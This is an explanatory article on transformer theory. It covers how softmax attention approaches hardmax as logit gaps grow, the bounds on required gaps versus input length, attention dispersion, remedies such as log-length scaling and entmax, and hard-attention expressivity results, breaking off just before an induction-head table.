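# The hardmax limit of softmax attention in transformer theory

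## What is softmax attention, and what is its hardmax limit?

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token in a sequence as a vector of numbers. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position gathers information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the architecture.

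Attention computes a weighted average over tokens. Softmax, the usual rule for choosing the weights, gives some weight to every available token. Many theorists replace it with hardmax, which puts all the weight on the token with the highest score. Softmax approaches hardmax as the differences between the scores grow. Many proofs about transformers assume hardmax, so how well they apply to real models depends partly on how close the two rules are.

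### From queries and keys to weights

An attention head is one copy of the attention mechanism. It has three learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The attention logit (or score) of position i for position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, scaled by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The logits of one query over all the positions it may attend to form an attention row. Most of the theory concerns a single row, so the first index can be dropped and the logits written s₁, …, sₙ. Softmax turns them into attention weights:

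αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors, α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ. A layer usually runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs.

Language models that generate text also use a causal mask, which sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i. Since exp(−∞) is zero, no position draws on later tokens, and the row for the i-th token has i unmasked entries. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that softmax without a mask never gives a weight of exactly 0, and gives a weight of exactly 1 only when the row has a single position.

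### Temperature, and why only differences count

To make attention sharper or flatter, one can multiply every logit by a positive factor β, the inverse temperature, before applying softmax:

αⱼ(β) = exp(βsⱼ) / (exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βsₙ))

The temperature is τ = 1/β. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula is the Boltzmann distribution. Standard softmax has β = 1. The weights all approach 1/n as β falls to zero, and the weight on the highest logit grows as β rises.

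Dividing one weight by another cancels the denominator and leaves αⱼ/αₖ = exp(β(sⱼ − sₖ)). This ratio depends on the logits only through their difference, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. This property is called shift invariance. For example, the rows (5, 3, 1) and (105, 103, 101) have identical weights. A large logit is therefore not evidence of sharp attention unless the other logits in the row are known.

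Subtracting 5 from each logit in the row (5, 3, 1) gives (0, −2, −4), whose exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing these by their sum, 1.154, gives weights of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Multiplying the original logits by 5 increases the first logit's lead over the second from 2 to 10. The first token's weight rises to about 0.99995, while the second's falls to about 0.00005 and the third's to about two billionths, so for most purposes this head now copies the first value vector.

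Dividing by √d in the logit formula moves softmax away from hardmax. *Attention Is All You Need* justifies the division by suggesting that dot products grow large when keys have many entries, which would push softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small and training stalls. Softmax is close to hardmax in those regions. A trained model can still have sharp attention, though, because larger query and key matrices can undo the scaling. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, omits the factor on the ground that it helps optimisation but does not affect what the network can express.

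### Ties, and three kinds of hard attention

The row (5, 5, 1) behaves differently because its first two scores are tied. Multiplying them by β leaves them tied, so their weights are equal for every β. At β = 1 the weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. At β = 5 the third weight is about one billionth. As β grows, the weights tend to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

A definition of hard attention therefore has to include a rule for ties. Let M be the highest logit in the row, I the set of positions that reach it, and |I| the number of those positions. Three rules are in common use:

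- Average-hard attention: αⱼ = 1/|I| if j is in I, and 0 otherwise.
- Leftmost unique-hard attention: αⱼ = 1 if j is the smallest index in I, and 0 otherwise.
- Rightmost unique-hard attention: αⱼ = 1 if j is the largest index in I, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Weights for (5, 3, 1) | Weights for (5, 5, 1) | Weights for (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
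| Average-hard | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Leftmost unique-hard | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rightmost unique-hard | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The rules differ only when positions tie for the highest logit. When every position ties, average-hard attention takes the mean of all the values, which lets it count. For example, if the value is 1 at every letter "a" and 0 elsewhere, an average-hard head whose logits are all equal outputs the fraction of the input that is "a", while a unique-hard head outputs the value at one position. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, use this ability to show that average-hard transformers can recognise languages that unique-hard ones cannot.

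### The limit, and what it leaves out

Average-hard attention is the version that softmax converges to. To see why, multiply the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(−βM):

αⱼ(β) = exp(−β(M − sⱼ)) / (|I| + Σ exp(−β(M − sₖ)))

Here the sum runs over the positions k outside I. For a position in I, the numerator is exactly 1. For every other position, M − sⱼ is positive, so the exponential shrinks to zero as β grows. The sum in the denominator has finitely many such terms, so it also shrinks to zero. The weights therefore converge to 1/|I| for positions in I and 0 for all others. Merrill (2019) states the result in this form.

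Softmax attention converges to unique-hard attention only for rows without a tie for the maximum. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) state a theorem in which the limit picks the lowest-indexed maximum, but the proof beneath it correctly gives (1/2, 1/2) for two equal entries. For softmax to imitate a leftmost or rightmost rule, the tie must first be broken in the logits, which Yang and colleagues do by adding a small term that depends on position.

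The argument is pointwise, meaning that it fixes a single row and lets β grow, and it gives no rate of convergence. If the tied row changes slightly to (5, 4.99, 1), the limit becomes (1, 0, 0). But at β = 5, which was large enough for (5, 3, 1), the first two weights are still about 0.51 and 0.49. At every finite β, some rows are still this far from their limit, because hardmax jumps when the two largest logits swap order, while softmax changes continuously.

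The argument also does not establish uniform convergence over input length. Suppose one token has logit 5, all the others have logit 3, and β is 5. The top token has a weight of about 0.9999 in a row of three tokens, 0.957 in a row of a thousand, and only about 0.02 in a row of a million, because the small weights on the other tokens add up. As β goes to infinity, the top token's weight tends to 1 in all three cases. Finding the gap needed for a row of length n takes a separate calculation.

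Merrill's 2019 paper has the same restriction at the level of whole networks. He proves that if a network decides a formal language correctly in the limit of infinitely large parameters, then for any length bound m, some finite scaling of the parameters makes the network correct on every string shorter than m. The proof finds how large the scale must be for each string and takes the largest of these values, which exists because only finitely many strings are shorter than m. Without a length bound there may be no largest scale, and the theorem does not establish that one set of weights works at every length.

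### Where the idealisations came from

In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) introduced the averaging version, in which r tied positions each receive weight 1/r. They wanted to show that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. They gave up softmax because hard attention lets a model attend directly to a specific position, and because their formal setting allows only rational numbers and rational functions, and softmax is not a rational function.

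Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, took the term "hard attention" from Pérez and colleagues but defined it as selecting a single position, with ties going to the earliest. Unlike them, he aimed to prove that there are simple languages transformers cannot recognise. In defence of hard attention, he cited studies of trained models which had found that attention often concentrates on one or a few positions, and that the most important heads do so clearly.

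In a 2019 paper, Merrill instead multiplies all the parameters of a network by a factor and lets that factor go to infinity. He first called the result the asymptotic network. He explains in his 2021 notes, *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, that later work switched to "saturated", partly to avoid confusion with asymptotic notation. Attention in a saturated transformer is average-hard, but saturation is a stronger assumption than average-hard attention because it also turns smooth squashing functions elsewhere in the network into step functions. Raising β in one attention row does not change those functions.

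Merrill was careful not to claim too much for the idealisation. In his 2019 experiments, two types of recurrent network that have only finite memory in the limit still learned a counting task, and generalised from training strings with up to 1,000 repetitions of each letter to strings with more than 2,000. When he added a little noise to their activations, overall accuracy fell from nearly 100% to roughly 50%. A third type, the LSTM, can count even in the limit, and the noise did not reduce its accuracy. These networks were not transformers, but the result suggests that a saturated model may describe the strategies that survive noise better than it describes everything a network can do. Training provides another argument for the idealisation. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found that transformer parameters grow during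 training, and proved that such growth brings a network closer to its saturated version.

This history left the terminology inconsistent. Pérez and colleagues use "hard attention" to mean average-hard attention, while Hahn uses it to mean leftmost unique-hard attention. "Saturated attention" is another name for average-hard attention. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), explains who used which term. The tie rule is worth checking before comparing two theorems.

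### Why theorists prefer selection to averaging

The advantage of hard attention is clearest in the Turing machine construction. At each step, the transformer must recover the symbol on the tape cell that the machine is about to read. It attends to the most recent step at which the machine wrote to that cell and copies the symbol. With hardmax the copy is exact, so no copying error carries over to the next step.

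Softmax would mix in symbols from other steps. Suppose the three positions in the row of scores (5, 3, 1) hold the values 0, 1 and 1. Hardmax returns 0, and softmax returns about 0.133. That may be close enough for one lookup, but the error passes into the next layer, where it alters new queries and keys. A proof about softmax has to control such errors at every layer and for every input length, which a proof about hardmax avoids by treating the head as a lookup.

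Selection also helps with impossibility proofs. If each head takes its value from one position, a theorist can fix a few input symbols so that the heads attend to them, and then show that most of the remaining input has no effect on the output. Hahn's argument works this way and needs no assumptions about activation functions or parameter size. Under softmax, every unmasked token keeps some influence, so Hahn had to use a different proof with added smoothness assumptions. Practitioners prefer softmax because it is easier to train with gradient descent.

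Hardmax is also easy to confuse with the limit transformer, because the two often appear together in work on length generalization (correct performance on inputs longer than those seen in training). Hardmax is a rule for turning one row of logits into weights, obtained from softmax as β goes to infinity. A limit transformer is a whole idealised model with unlimited context, which represents a sequence of ordinary transformers whose context windows grow to infinity. Its heads don't have to put all their weight on one token.

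## How large must the logit gap be, and how does that depend on input length?

In any single row, softmax approaches hardmax as the gap between the highest logit and the rest grows. The gap needed depends on the number of other tokens, because each of them keeps a small weight and these weights add up. It grows only with the logarithm of the input length. But if a model's logits are bounded, a long enough input will spread the weight in every softmax row thinly across many tokens.

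### The bound for a single winner

Suppose one token, the winner, has the highest logit M, and each of the other n − 1 tokens, its competitors, has a logit of at most M − γ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(M) gives the winner's weight:

α = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(M − sₖ)))

The sum runs over the competitors. It equals the odds against the winner, meaning the competitors' combined weight divided by the winner's. Each of its n − 1 terms is at most e^(−γ), so

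α ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−γ))

The two sides are equal when every competing logit is exactly γ below the largest. With inverse temperature β, γ becomes βγ.

To guarantee the winner a weight of 1 − δ, the odds against it must be at most δ/(1 − δ). Solving for γ gives

γ ≥ ln((n − 1)(1 − δ)/δ) = ln(n − 1) + ln((1 − δ)/δ)

The required gap is therefore the sum of a length term and a precision term. Making the input ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the gap, and so does cutting a small δ by a factor of ten. The table gives the gap needed when every competing logit is exactly that far below the largest.

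| Input length n | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.9 | Weight 0.99 | Weight 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |

With a fixed gap, however, the guarantee weakens as the input grows. For a gap of 10, as in the earlier example, it falls from about 0.96 at n = 1,000 to 0.02 at n = 1,000,000. It reaches one half at about 22,000 tokens (e^10) and soon after falls almost in proportion to 1/n.

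These are worst-case bounds, and the winner's actual weight can be much higher. Suppose a row has 1,000 tokens, with nine competitors' logits 10 below the winner's and the other 990 20 below. The bound still guarantees only 0.96, but the winner's weight is about 0.9996 because the 990 distant tokens contribute almost nothing. The bound can also be loose when the gap is tiny. In the row (5, 4.99, 1), the gap is 0.01 and the bound guarantees little more than a third, but the first two tokens share nearly all the weight, so the winner gets about half. The gap and the length are enough for a guarantee, but the exact weight depends on all the competitors' logits.

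### From weights to outputs

A head passes on a weighted average of values, so the error that matters is the error in that average. Let v* be the winner's value and ε the off-maximum mass, the total weight on the competitors. Hardmax returns v*. Since the weights sum to 1, the softmax output differs from it by

Σ αⱼ(vⱼ − v*)

summed over the competitors. The size of this difference is at most ε times the largest distance between a competitor's value and v*. If no value vector is longer than V, two values can be at most 2V apart, and the error is at most 2εV. The weight bound gives ε ≤ (n − 1)e^(−γ), so the error is also at most 2V(n − 1)e^(−γ). Yang and colleagues credit an earlier bound on the difference between softmax and average-hard attention to a 2022 paper by Edelman and colleagues.

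When the values are bits, 0 or 1, the error is at most ε, and a feed-forward network can then remove it. Yang and colleagues describe a small one that maps every number up to 1/4 to exactly 0 and every number from 3/4 upwards to exactly 1. A head that looks up one bit then needs a weight of only 0.75 on the right token, which requires a logit gap of ln(3(n − 1)), or about 8.0 at n = 1,000 and 14.9 at n = 1,000,000.

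Without such rounding, errors accumulate across layers. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for a single transformer layer in which the new error is proportional to n·e^(−βγ), and any error already in the layer's input grows by a factor proportional to β. Raising β therefore reduces the error from imperfect selection but makes the layer more sensitive to errors from earlier layers.

The gap may also shrink as the input grows. Theorists often build transformers whose gap is 1/n or 1/n², because the scores have to distinguish neighbouring positions among n. With a gap of 1/n at n = 1,000, guaranteeing a weight of 0.99 requires a β of about 11,500. For whole networks, Yang and colleagues prove that if the gap is 1/nᵏ and the entries of the input vectors grow no faster than a power of n, a β of order nᵏ log n is enough to keep the output close to that of the average-hard network.

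### Several tied winners

If m tokens tie for the highest logit, softmax gives them equal weights at every β, so the only question is how much weight they hold together. The same steps give a combined weight of at least

1 / (1 + ((n − m)/m)e^(−γ))

and the gap that guarantees a combined weight of 1 − δ is

γ ≥ ln((n − m)(1 − δ)/(mδ))

Here γ is the gap between the tied logits and the highest logit below them. The output error relative to average-hard attention is again at most 2εV.

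The required gap now depends on length only through the number of competitors per winner. Ten tied tokens in a row of 1,000 have 99 competitors each, so they need a gap of 9.2 to receive a combined weight of 0.99, the same gap a single winner needs in a row of 100. If the tied tokens make up a fixed share of the input, the required gap does not grow with length. When half the tokens tie, a gap of 4.6 is enough at every length. Softmax therefore needs a much smaller gap to average over a large tied group than to pick out one token.

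### When length does not matter

The required gap grows with n because the worst case places every competitor just below the winner. If the scores keep falling with distance from the winner, the sum stays finite however long the row is. Yang and colleagues prove this for rows in which the logit drops by at least γ with each step away from the winning position j*:

sⱼ ≤ sⱼ* − γ|j − j*|

At most two tokens lie at each distance k, one on either side, and each adds at most e^(−kγ) to the odds against the winner. Summing over k bounds the total odds by 2e^(−γ)/(1 − e^(−γ)). The off-maximum mass is then at most 2e^(−γ)/(1 + e^(−γ)), and the output error is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value. Neither bound depends on n. At any length, a logit drop of γ = 3 per step keeps the error below a fifth of the largest value, and a drop of 5.3 gives the winner a weight of at least 0.99.

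Yang and colleagues also treat a lookup in which each position's value is its own index, so the largest value is n. They give position j the score −γ(j − t)², where t is the index to retrieve. If γ is at least 1, the error is at most 1.5e^(−γ) for every n, because the weights shrink faster than the values grow as j moves away from t.

With a drop of 5.3 per step and 1,000 tokens, the lowest logit in such a row is at least 2,600 below the highest, even if the highest is in the middle. Yang and colleagues reach such ranges by using position embeddings that grow with n or a temperature that falls as n grows.

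ALiBi, a position scheme used in some language models, applies a gentler version of the same idea by subtracting from each logit a penalty proportional to the token's distance from the query. If the rest of the logit is bounded, the total weight on tokens beyond a given distance has an upper bound that does not depend on n. However, a distant token can have the largest logit only if its content outweighs the penalty. In *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?*, Godavarti (2026) compares ALiBi with schemes that encode position by rotating queries and keys. Godavarti proves, in a simplified model of attention, that no choice of rotations can guarantee that a nearby signal survives as the number of distant tokens grows, and that the logit scale needed to suppress those tokens grows with the logarithm of their number. In experiments with small trained transformers, the performance of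 models that used rotations alone degraded at extreme lengths, while that of models with ALiBi stayed roughly flat.

### Bounded logits force dispersion

The gap in a row cannot be larger than the spread D, the difference between the row's highest and lowest logits. If D is bounded, so is the gap, but the required gap keeps growing with the input length n. A lemma in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) states that if all logits lie between two constants A and B, and the temperature is fixed and positive, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

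The proof takes two lines. Let D = B − A. The numerator of any weight is at most exp(βB), and the denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least exp(βA). Swapping the two constants gives the lower limit:

e^(−βD)/n ≤ αⱼ ≤ e^(βD)/n

Since β and D are constants, both limits fall as 1/n. This decline, called dispersion, affects every token in the row, however sharp the head was on short inputs.

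Veličković and colleagues then show that ordinary transformers meet the lemma's condition. If input vectors come from a finite set, such as a vocabulary, they all lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map bounded regions to bounded regions. Attention averages its value vectors, so its output stays within the region they span. The queries, the keys and their dot products therefore stay within limits that do not depend on n. For any threshold, if the input is long enough, every weight in every head that attends to the whole input falls below that threshold. The argument does not apply to heads that attend only to a fixed window, position embeddings that grow without bound, discontinuous layers or a temperature that falls with n. Hahn proved a related lemma that bounds how much one input symbol can change the output of a softmax transformer.

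Dispersion leads to wrong answers on simple tasks. Suppose a model with one attention head must report the largest item in a list, and the list holds one large item followed by n − 1 copies of a smaller one. Once the large item's weight falls below the smallest difference the computer's number format can register, the head's output is the same as for a list containing only the smaller item. The two lists have different correct answers, so the model gets at least one wrong. Veličković and colleagues point out that the argument only requires the weight to tend to zero. It would still hold if the large item's weight fell more slowly than the others, for example as (log n)/n.

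The input length at which softmax can no longer put most of its weight on one token depends on the logit spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's open models, using a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B, with an average of 5.82. For n tokens and a spread of D, the largest possible weight is 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−D)), which occurs when one token has the highest logit and all the others share the lowest. At Gemma 2B's average spread, this ceiling falls to 0.5 at about 300 tokens and 0.07 at 4,000. At its largest spread, the ceiling is 0.998 at 4,000 tokens and falls to 0.5 at about 2.6 million. For the head with the largest spread in Gemma 7B, it falls to 0.5 only beyond 100 trillion tokens. An average head in these models therefore could not have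 acted as a hard selector over the whole file. A few heads could do so at any practical length, if the limits measured on this file hold for other inputs.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a wide spread requires large weights or large input vectors. The spread is at most twice the product of the largest singular value of the query matrix, the largest singular value of the key matrix, the length of the vector that forms the query, and the length of the longest vector that forms a key. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Layer normalisation rescales vectors to a standard size, which limits the two lengths, so a sharp head depends mainly on query and key matrices with large singular values.

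### A test on finding the maximum

To study dispersion in a model small enough to understand, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to output the class label of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels. They trained the network for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384, averaging the results over ten training runs.

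| Number of items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

Guessing would score 10%, so the standard network had lost nearly all of its ability at the largest size. Its attention weights peaked sharply on the right item at the training sizes but drifted towards uniform at larger ones. Veličković and colleagues also prompted Gemma 2B to find the maximum of a list. As they lengthened the list, the entropy of the first-layer heads, a measure of how evenly they spread their weight, rose similarly.

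The fall in accuracy has a second cause besides dispersion. When n items have random priorities between 0 and 1, the two highest get closer as n grows, with an average difference of 1/(n + 1). That is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. The network has to rank closer items as well as outweigh more of them, so even a perfect argmax over its logits would make mistakes. Veličković and colleagues point out that setting the temperature to zero after training makes the answer worse if the wrong item has the highest logit.

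Their remedy, adaptive temperature, is milder. It computes the entropy of a row's weights and lowers the temperature when the entropy is high. To decide how far to lower it, they collected cases in which the largest item had not received the highest logit, found the temperature that maximized that item's weight, and fitted a curve to the results. The rule never raises the temperature above 1. It improved the trained network's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points at 1,024 items and 1.6 at 16,384, without changing any parameters.

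Veličković and colleagues also tried the rule on CLRS-Text, a set of thirty tasks in which a language model carries out standard algorithms such as sorting. Applying the rule only at test time did not work well, because one number often spans several tokens and a head should then not focus on just one. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with the rule in place, the model did better than with ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all the tasks; exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort. They call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

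### Scaling the logits with log n

Because the required gap grows as ln n, a more direct remedy is to multiply the logits by a factor that grows at the same rate. This is called log-length scaling.

Suppose the winner leads every competitor by the same amount Δ before scaling, and set β = c·ln n for some constant c. Each competitor then contributes exp(−cΔ ln n) = n^(−cΔ) to the odds against the winner. There are n − 1 competitors, so the odds are about

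n · n^(−cΔ) = n^(1 − cΔ)

The limit depends on the sign of the exponent. If c is below 1/Δ, the odds grow without limit and the winner's weight tends to zero. If c is above 1/Δ, the odds tend to zero and the weight tends to one. At c = 1/Δ, the odds tend to one and the weight tends to one half. For example, with Δ = 1 and c = 0.5, the winner's weight is 0.03 at n = 1,000 and 0.001 at n = 1,000,000. With c = 1.5, it is 0.97 and 0.999.

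Log-length scaling therefore does not guarantee sharp attention. The dispersion lemma assumes constant β, so it no longer applies directly, but under this scaling its upper bound becomes n^(cD − 1), which still tends to zero if c < 1/D. For every fixed Δ, attention disperses if β grows more slowly than log n and converges to hard selection if β grows faster.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, turn this switch into a theorem about a whole attention layer. They set the query, key and value matrices to the identity and represent the tokens as vectors of length 1 once normalised. In the simplest version, every two distinct tokens have the same dot product ρ, between 0 and 1. A token's dot product with itself is 1, so each token is the winner of its own row, and it leads all the others by Δ = 1 − ρ. With β = c·ln n and no residual connection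 (the usual shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output), the similarity between two tokens after the layer tends to one of three limits:

- If c < 1/(1 − ρ), the limit is 1. Every token attends almost uniformly, and all of them collapse to a single direction in one step.
- If c = 1/(1 − ρ), the limit is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the similarity rises to 0.8.
- If c > 1/(1 − ρ), the limit is ρ. Each token attends only to itself, and the layer leaves it unchanged.

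Chen and colleagues find the same threshold in the gradients used for training. In this model, the gradient through the attention step vanishes below the threshold but not above it. They also consider unequal similarities. If the dot products range from ρ₁ to ρ₂, tokens move closer together when c is below 1/(1 − ρ₁), and the layer does nothing when c is above 1/(1 − ρ₂). Under further assumptions, there is an intermediate phase in which each token attends to a small group of similar tokens. Their simulations with random vectors showed a sharp transition in high dimensions and a smoother one in low dimensions.

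This model sets the query and key matrices to the identity, so the only token a head can select is the query token itself, which makes hard selection a failure. A head with learned matrices can give its highest score to a different token, and then a weight near 1 produces a useful lookup. The threshold is in the same place for such a head, because it depends only on Δ and the number of competitors, but the conclusion about which side of it is better does not carry over.

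Practitioners were already using this kind of scaling. Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies the logits by a constant times log n, which is equivalent to replacing the base e in softmax with a power of n. According to Yang and colleagues, experiments by Nakanishi, and earlier ones by Chiang and Cholak, found that such scaling can improve length generalization. Chen and colleagues list a factor of log n for the Qwen language models and SWAN-GPT, and (log n)² for YaRN, a method of extending a model's context window. They present their theorem as justifying the scaling in YaRN and Qwen. But (log n)² eventually exceeds c·log n for every constant c, so their model would put YaRN above the threshold for long enough inputs.

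### Why other score patterns give other laws

The log n law assumes that the gap between the highest score and the others stays fixed as n grows. In general, the ratio of the attention weight on all other tokens to the weight on the top-scoring token is the sum of e^(−βg) over those other tokens, where g is how far each one's score lies below the highest. The β at which attention begins to concentrate on the top token therefore depends on how many tokens lie at each gap, and different assumptions about that distribution give different laws.

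Suppose the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of n draws is about √(2 ln n), and Chen and colleagues note that the gaps between the few highest scores shrink in proportion to 1/√(ln n). Near the top, the number of scores within g of the highest grows roughly as exp(g√(2 ln n)). The factor e^(−βg) decreases faster than this number grows only if β exceeds about √(2 ln n), so the critical β grows in proportion to √(ln n). Chen and colleagues report that Giorlandino and Goldt found a transition at the same scale in 2025 for correlated normal scores, using a method from statistical physics.

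Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, start from the positions of the keys instead. They fix one query and draw n keys at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions. The logit is β times the dot product, so a key falls behind a perfect match by half its squared distance from the query. Softmax gives comparable weights to keys whose dot products differ by no more than about 1/β, which means keys within a distance of about 1/√β from the query. The surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so the expected number of keys in that region is proportional to

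n · β^(−(d−1)/2)

This number is of order one when β is of order n^(2/(d−1)), which is polynomial in n. Bruno and colleagues prove that attention has three regimes around this scale. When β grows more slowly, every weight tends to zero. When β grows at this rate, the few keys nearest to the query have sizeable but random weights, and no single key has all the weight. When β grows faster, the weight on the nearest key tends to 1, as in hardmax. In simulations with five dimensions, where the predicted scale is √n, the largest weight changed from small to nearly 1 at about that scale.

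| Pattern of competing scores | Critical β | Growth from n = 1,000 to n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All a fixed distance Δ below the winner | (ln n)/Δ | 2 times |
| Independent normal draws | about √(2 ln n) | 1.4 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 5 | proportional to n^(1/2) | 32 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 128 | proportional to n^(2/127) | 1.1 times |

In high dimensions, the polynomial law is almost flat over these lengths, although it eventually outgrows the logarithmic one. The last row also needs caution, because the theorem keeps d fixed while n goes to infinity, and no realistic context has enough keys to fill a 128-dimensional sphere densely. Bruno and colleagues show that if the keys lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface sets the exponent. They regard the three laws as compatible because each applies to a different score pattern. Other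 researchers have begun counting score gaps in real models to find out which pattern trained heads follow.

Their results also show why small weights need not mean a wrong output. In this model a key's value is a fixed linear function of the key, so tokens near the query have similar values. As long as β grows with n, the head's output tends to the value of a perfect match in all three regimes. When β grows too slowly for selection, the head averages over more and more keys, but they all lie close to the query. The error bound of 2εV would be useless in this case, since ε tends to 1 while the error tends to zero. This reasoning does not apply to a head that must retrieve an arbitrary fact from one token, because the neighbouring keys may have unrelated values.

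### Replacing softmax

Another response is to use a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. The best-known family is entmax, which has a parameter a greater than 1 and assigns the weights

αⱼ = max(0, (a − 1)sⱼ − t)^(1/(a−1))

where the threshold t makes the weights sum to 1. As a approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax. The case a = 2, called sparsemax, subtracts the threshold from each logit and replaces negative results with zero.

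The required gap then does not depend on n. A single winner receives all the weight when (a − 1)M − t equals 1 and every competitor falls at or below the threshold, which happens exactly when the gap is at least 1/(a − 1). This minimum is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for a = 1.5. Under sparsemax, a winner with a gap of only 0.5 still keeps at least half the weight at any length, because any two tokens with positive weights differ in weight by exactly the difference between their logits.

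Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that entmax can avoid dispersion on bounded logits. Adding a token to a softmax row always takes some weight from the others, while adding one below the entmax threshold leaves the other weights unchanged. Because entmax can also ignore tokens that matter, they add a scaling factor of the form δ + β(log n)^γ. Here β and γ are learned quantities that can vary by head and by query, not the inverse temperature and the gap. A negative γ makes the scaling weaken as the input grows. On a task that requires looking up stored associations, small models trained with their method, ASEntmax, on 64-token sequences still reached 95.3% accuracy at about 65,000 tokens. ASEntmax also generalised to long inputs better than Scalable-Softmax and adaptive temperature.

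Vasylenko and colleagues also tested the logarithmic rule in ordinary language modelling. They trained a transformer with 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens and let each head learn its own scaling factor for every position. The heads learned clearly different curves. The form δ + β·log n fitted many of them poorly, and a form that allowed a power of the logarithm fitted consistently better.

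## What have theorists proved by assuming hard attention?

Research on expressive power concerns which tasks a transformer could perform with the best possible weights, whether or not training would find them. Theorists usually study this using formal languages, which are sets of strings over a finite alphabet. A transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The same weights must work for strings of every length. Otherwise the question would be nearly trivial, because a large enough network can memorise the answers for all strings up to a fixed length.

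Three languages serve as standard tests:

- PARITY: strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Some authors use an even number, which only flips the answer.
- MAJORITY: strings with more 1s than 0s.
- DYCK-1: correctly matched brackets of one type, such as (()()).

### Attention as an instruction

Hard attention lets a theorist treat a head as one line of a program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language built on this idea. Its elementwise operations change each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Its attention operations are "select", which marks the pairs of positions that satisfy some condition, and "aggregate", which gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. In an example from *Tracr* (2023), a position that selects the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30 receives 15.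 Together, the two operations are equivalent to average-hard attention with a logit of 1 for every marked pair and 0 for the rest, except that RASP returns 0 when a position selects nothing.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) defines B-RASP, a version of RASP for unique-hard attention in which every value is true or false. An attention instruction in B-RASP has a mask, a condition, a value and a default. For each position i, it finds the rightmost (or leftmost) unmasked position j that meets the condition and returns the value at j. If no position meets the condition, it returns the default.

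To compile this into a transformer, they set the logit to 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. If the condition holds nowhere, all the logits tie at 0 and the head still selects some position, so the compiled network also checks whether the selected position meets the condition and substitutes the default if it does not.

### The induction head

An induction head finds the most recent earlier copy of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Interpretability researchers have linked such heads to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Yang, Chiang and Angluin give a B-RASP program for a closely related task, on strings in which letters and digits alternate. Two layers are enough, with rightmost tie-breaking and a strict causal mask, which lets each position attend only to earlier positions.

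1. In the first layer, all the logits are equal. The rightmost of the tied positions is the one immediately before the current position, so every position copies the previous token and stores it beside its own.
2. In the second layer, the query is the current token and the key is the stored previous token. The logit is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The head selects the rightmost match and outputs the token at that position.

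The table follows the string a3b2b1a2c1a up to its last letter, where the query is "a".

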